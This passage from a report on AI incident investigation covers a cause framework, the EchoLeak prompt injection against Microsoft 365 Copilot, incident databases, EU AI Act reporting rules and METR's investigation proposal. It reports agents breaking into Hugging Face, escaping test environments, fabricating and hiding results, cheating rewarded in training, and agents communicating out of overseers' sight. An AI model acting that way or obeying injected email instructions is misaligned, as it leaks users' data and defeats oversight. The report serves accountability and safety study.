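Neither method was designed for a machine that plans its own actions. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, therefore proposed a framework with three kinds of cause:

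- System factors are choices in development that stay the same wherever the agent works. They include its training data, the learning method, its standing instructions and the software that connects it to its tools.
- Contextual factors belong to the particular occasion, such as a vague task, more access than the agent needs, or a web page with false information.
- Cognitive errors are failures in what the agent did with all this. It may overlook something, misunderstand it, choose badly or carry out a good choice badly.

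Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" to describe flaws that an observer can see in an agent's behaviour, without claiming that agents think as people do. They expect system and contextual factors to lead to a cognitive error, which then leads to the incident. Some causes fit in two categories. A badly specified reward, for example, is part of the system but also defines the task, and the analyst should put it in the category that suggests the most useful repair.

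Their worked example is EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that can read a user's email. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions, and Copilot would then reveal confidential information without the user doing anything. Researchers found the weakness and reported it, and Microsoft fixed it. This was a good catch of a latent condition. Ezell and colleagues could establish the following from public information:

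| Kind of cause | What the public record shows | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | Copilot's software did not filter out the malicious instructions, or stop the confidential data from leaving | How the filters worked, and what Microsoft changed |
| Contextual factors | The attacker's email was in an inbox that Copilot could read | Which kinds of email would succeed |
| Cognitive errors | Copilot followed the hidden instructions | Whether it mistook them for the user's request, or identified them as malicious and complied anyway |

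The last gap matters most for choosing a fix. If Copilot could not distinguish the attacker's instructions from the user's, Microsoft would need to mark the source of each instruction more clearly, but this would achieve little if Copilot could distinguish them and followed the attacker's anyway. To decide between the two explanations, investigators would need the model's written reasoning, which is imperfect evidence because it does not always match the process that produced the answer.

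The framework leaves out most organisational factors. Applied to the Hugging Face intrusion, it would cover the impossible tasks, the shared credential and the training that rewarded cheating, but it has no obvious place for the on-call staff's advice or the team whose observation in May led to no action. HFACS has two levels for such factors, so an investigator of an AI company would benefit from using both frameworks.

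Investigators depend on records, whatever their method. Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep full logs of the inputs and outputs of each part of an agent, and to give investigators the sensitive parts on request. In 2025, Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, or up to two years when it detected a policy violation. Some customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements that the companies would store nothing. These limits protect privacy, but an incident can go unnoticed for longer than the logs are kept. Anthropic took about seven months to discover the earliest of its agents' break-ins. It still had the transcript because the agent was taking a test, but if a customer's agent had done the same, the log might have been gone.

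### What AI incident databases can show

Several organisations collect reports of AI incidents in public databases. The AI Incident Database and the incident monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) both draw on news articles. They can show which industries have incidents, what kind of harm results, and whether the harm arose during a system's development or use. Developers can also use them to check whether something similar has happened elsewhere.

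Incident databases are much weaker on causes. One entry attributes a Korean chatbot's offensive remarks about minorities to "distributional bias". Ezell and colleagues point out that a developer cannot learn from this whether, for example, poor instructions to the people who rated the chatbot's answers were to blame. They also cite two crashes of the same type of self-driving vehicle, one involving unexpected braking and the other a misread stop sign. A simple classification might record both as collisions with similar injuries and the same technical cause.

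Incident databases cannot give accident rates, because nobody knows how many uses of AI went well for each failure that reached the news. A rise in entries may reflect more accidents, more use or more interest from journalists. Near misses are probably the largest gap in the databases. Reporters write about harm, so an agent that gets onto the internet but does nothing there is unlikely to make the news.

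A May 2026 report by METR gives some idea of how much the public record misses. It covers AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and draws on non-public information from the companies. According to The Decoder, it documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, such as by escaping from test environments or inventing results and hiding what they had done. Incidents like these could have warned the companies before July. However, METR depended on what the four companies chose to share, so the count is a poor guide to how often agents behave this way.

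### What European law requires

Governments can compel companies to report what journalists cannot see. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, a category that includes some of the systems public authorities use to decide on benefits. In draft guidelines, the European Commission (2025) listed the four harms that make an incident "serious":

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
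- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, the provider must normally report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The limit is ten days for a death, and two days for disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement of the law. The provider may send an incomplete report first. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law of that month had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 at the earliest.

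Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* explains. Under a voluntary code of practice, they have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) adds that companies must send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The reports must cover the chain of events and the root cause, but when Ezell and colleagues wrote, the EU had not yet explained how to carry out a root cause analysis or what information to base it on.

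Article 73 does not cover near misses, because each of its four conditions requires actual harm. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. However, the Future of Life Institute describes the code's reporting duty in terms of serious incidents only. OpenAI would therefore probably not have had to report anything to the AI Office in late May or on 27 June 2026, when its staff had seen agents communicating but nobody had yet come to harm. European lawmakers had a model for a broader duty, because the OECD, whose approach the Commission tries to follow where it can, has a category for events that could plausibly lead to an incident.

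The deadlines also start only when a company becomes aware of an incident. OpenAI took nine days to work out that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face, and a five-day limit would not have made it notice sooner. Monitoring its agents badly may even give a company more time to report.

To preserve evidence, Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires a provider to tell the authorities before altering a system in a way that could affect a later investigation of an incident's causes. The Commission also wants providers to track relevant information before a serious incident occurs. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that signs of the lead-up to an incident are often scattered, and someone may have overwritten them by the time the provider finds out. For example, OpenAI's rebuild of its package store cleared away the agents' message board.

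An AI provider that reports an incident has less protection than an American pilot who does. The Commission says that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal doubts that this will hold in practice. The FAA promises pilots that they will keep their certificates. Companies can hardly expect immunity for serious harm, and the aviation scheme also excludes accidents. But near misses leave no victim to compensate, so regulators would give up much less by making a similar promise for them, and it might bring in reports that the law does not currently require.

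### METR's call for independent investigations

Soon after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, METR proposed that AI companies log every incident in which agents misbehave and investigate the most serious ones in depth. It wants independent researchers to lead these investigations, or at least review them thoroughly.

METR proposes that investigators first establish what the agents did, which models took part, what safeguards were on, how the agents' reasoning developed, and whether they deceived people or worked together. The investigators would also assess whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances. They would then look for the origin of the behaviour in training and judge whether the company's planned fixes would address it.

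Investigating a precursor requires far more access than outsiders usually get. Investigators would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar episodes. The most thorough method would be an ablation test, in which developers retrain the model without part of the data to see whether the behaviour disappears. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that a narrower one could give the public the basic facts sooner.

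According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, METR and Redwood Research could not question the main model behind the intrusion in August. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted the model and that its own researchers could not use it either. Locking away a model that has just attacked another company is sensible, but it meant that nobody outside OpenAI could rerun the episode with different instructions, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, to find out what would have made the agents stop. A company could meet both needs by letting investigators run such a model on machines with no outside connection.

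METR's questions are mostly about the agents. An investigator who asked only those would learn why the agents tried to get out, but might not learn why OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July. The interviews with staff could fill this gap if investigators were free to ask about managers' decisions as well as the models. METR also has an interest in recommending these investigations, since it would be an obvious choice to carry them out, but that does not make the recommendation wrong.

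The proposal has no legal force, and it reserves the deepest investigations for the most serious incidents. Under it, OpenAI would have logged its agents' message board in May and perhaps not investigated further. A company could correct this by choosing a few of its logged near misses each year and investigating them as thoroughly as the most serious incidents, including with outside investigators. Some of these investigations would find nothing important, as expected given the rate of false alarms.
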